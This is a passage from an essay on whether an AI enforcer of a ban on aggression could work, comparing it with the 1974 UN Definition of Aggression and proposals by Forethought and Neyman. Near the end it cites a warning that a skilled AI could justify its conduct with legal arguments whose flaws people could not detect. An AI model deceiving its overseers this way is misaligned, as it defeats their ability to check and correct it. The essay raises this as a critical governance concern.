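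Help for an oppressed group is the hardest case. An AI enforcing this clause in 1971 would have stopped the Indian army at the border of East Pakistan, and the Pakistani army might have continued its killings there. Neyman's system would try to prevent the genocide, but Forethought's code covers only suffering on an astronomical scale, which might not include the murder of a few million people. A ban without an exception for rescuers is therefore acceptable only if the enforcer also protects people from their own rulers. To do that, it would need a definition of oppression, which the drafters of Article 7 never agreed on.

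### Where the comparison with states breaks down

A state usually carries on after the General Assembly calls it an aggressor. An AI enforcer would destroy the state's weapons, so a false finding could leave an innocent community defenceless. Real aggression is also rare compared with incidents that look suspicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enforcer examines 10,000 incidents a year, of which 10 are aggression. If it recognises all 10 but wrongly condemns 1 per cent of the others, only 10 of its roughly 110 findings of aggression will be right. For nine in ten findings to be right, it could wrongly condemn only about 0.01 per cent of the other incidents.

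If a treaty-following agent wrongly concludes that an action is illegal, it does nothing, and its own side may go undefended.

The second difference is that nobody could veto a finding. The permanent members of the Security Council accepted the 1974 Definition knowing that they could block its use against themselves. Without that protection, they would have fought much harder over phrases such as "other relevant circumstances". The contest might also begin well before the negotiations. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critique of the scenario, cites the supplement's warning that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share of space will compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Some comments on Neyman's proposal raise similar doubts, including one from a reader who did not believe that any major power would give up invasion as a last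 resort.

Neyman is more hopeful. He points out that the American states compromised on the slave trade and representation because they wanted a union, and he expects AI to help governments find similar bargains. But the compromise on the slave trade stopped Congress from banning the trade for twenty years. An AI enforcing such a bargain would enforce its bad clauses as reliably as its good ones.

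Bad clauses might also last longer if an AI enforced them. The UN Charter is very hard to amend too, but states can reinterpret it or quietly tolerate a breach, as most did over Kosovo. An enforcer that followed its text strictly would allow neither. Forethought recognises that the code could prevent moral progress if it is too broad and too hard to change, but that people will find ways round it if it is too narrow, or rewrite it for their own ends if it is too easy to change.

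An AI enforcer would have an easier task than the League of Nations in one respect, because it would often know who fired first. No independent party established this at Mainila in 1939. Constant monitoring would make a first-use rule much more workable, but it would require a great deal of surveillance and would not settle who owned a piece of land or what a vague phrase meant. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

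### Would a superintelligence need a definition at all?

All this drafting may be unnecessary, because a superintelligence would presumably understand what people meant by aggression better than any committee could define it. One of the people behind *AI 2040 Plan A* makes a similar argument about the scenario's hard definitions. AI systems might become good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, though the same person concedes that making them that good may be very difficult.

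Understanding what the drafters meant helps an AI only if they meant the same thing, and in 1974 they often did not. An AI that perfectly understood the British and Mexican delegates would find that they had opposite intentions about whether a state's purposes mattered. Preserving the delegates' minds, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, would also preserve their disagreement. The AI could pick one reading or devise a compromise, but it would then be making law that at least one party had not accepted.

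This reply does not apply to every case. No delegate disputed that invasion and bombardment belonged on the list, and nearly all of them would surely have excused a stray bullet if asked. In such cases, an AI that understood what the drafters meant would do better than one that followed their words literally. The reply is also weaker if the parties agree on how to fill gaps. Neyman suggests telling the AI to do whatever a fair bargain between the powers, weighted by their strength, would require. The AI would then be following instructions, though weaker communities would have good reason to reject that formula. *AGI and Lock-in* considers it possible that long reflection would bring the parties to the same view, but fifty years of argument between 1923 and 1974 did not.

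A written definition also lets the parties check what the enforcer does. Forethought wants guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only its code, and nobody can test such a guarantee if the code's meaning is unwritten. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a sufficiently skilled AI could justify its conduct with legal arguments whose flaws people could not detect. With a fixed list of acts, outsiders could at least compare each intervention with the list. Supporters of the 1933 definition made the same argument about the League.

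### Handling cases nobody foresaw

Voting is the most legitimate way to amend the text, but it is too slow for an emergency. Forethought suggests that if everyone voted for a new prohibition, nightwatchmen everywhere would adopt it. But messages take tens of thousands of years to cross a galaxy, and Forethought notes that the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving them. Neyman would require a consensus of the major powers, so each could veto the removal of any exception it had won. Voting also requires a rule about who can vote. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* pointed out that people could clone themselves to gain an advantage when space is later allocated, and clones could also swing a vote.

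The supplement reportedly discusses releasing space resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. According to the critique, people could also correct mistakes between rounds. The parties could similarly give the enforcer its powers for a fixed term and review the ban's text before renewing those powers.

An appeal body could decide individual cases faster. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting many copies of the original judge, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. This would help expose the kind of error that Suttle and Lillis found in current models, which often changed their decisions when the parties swapped places. A single central body would keep rulings consistent, but a flaw in it would affect everyone, so *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that several interpreters settle their differences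 before anyone applies the result. An appeal would be of little use to a community that had already lost its weapons and then been invaded.

The enforcer could also have a duty to ask before acting. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an AI whose aim is to do what a central interpreter wants would ask for clarification in unfamiliar situations. Asking would work for a military build-up that takes months, but not for missiles already in flight or if the interpreter was several light years away.

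Graded responses are the best first step, because they limit the harm of acting on a mistake. Forethought would make surveillance stricter for greater dangers, tolerating some tax evasion but no attempt to destroy the universe. For aggression, the mildest effective response might be to halt both sides without naming an aggressor, as the Security Council tried to do over Cyprus in 1974. Pezzano's condition for such an order is that it must replace the victim's own defence, which an AI enforcer, unlike the Council, could usually ensure. The AI would need to know only who was using force and where, and an appeal body could decide later who was to blame.

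Besides halting the fighting, the enforcer would have to send troops back to where they were before it began. Otherwise a fast attacker would keep whatever it had seized before the enforcer stepped in. Even then, a halt would not protect people whose own rulers were killing them, and it would stop anyone else from coming to their aid.
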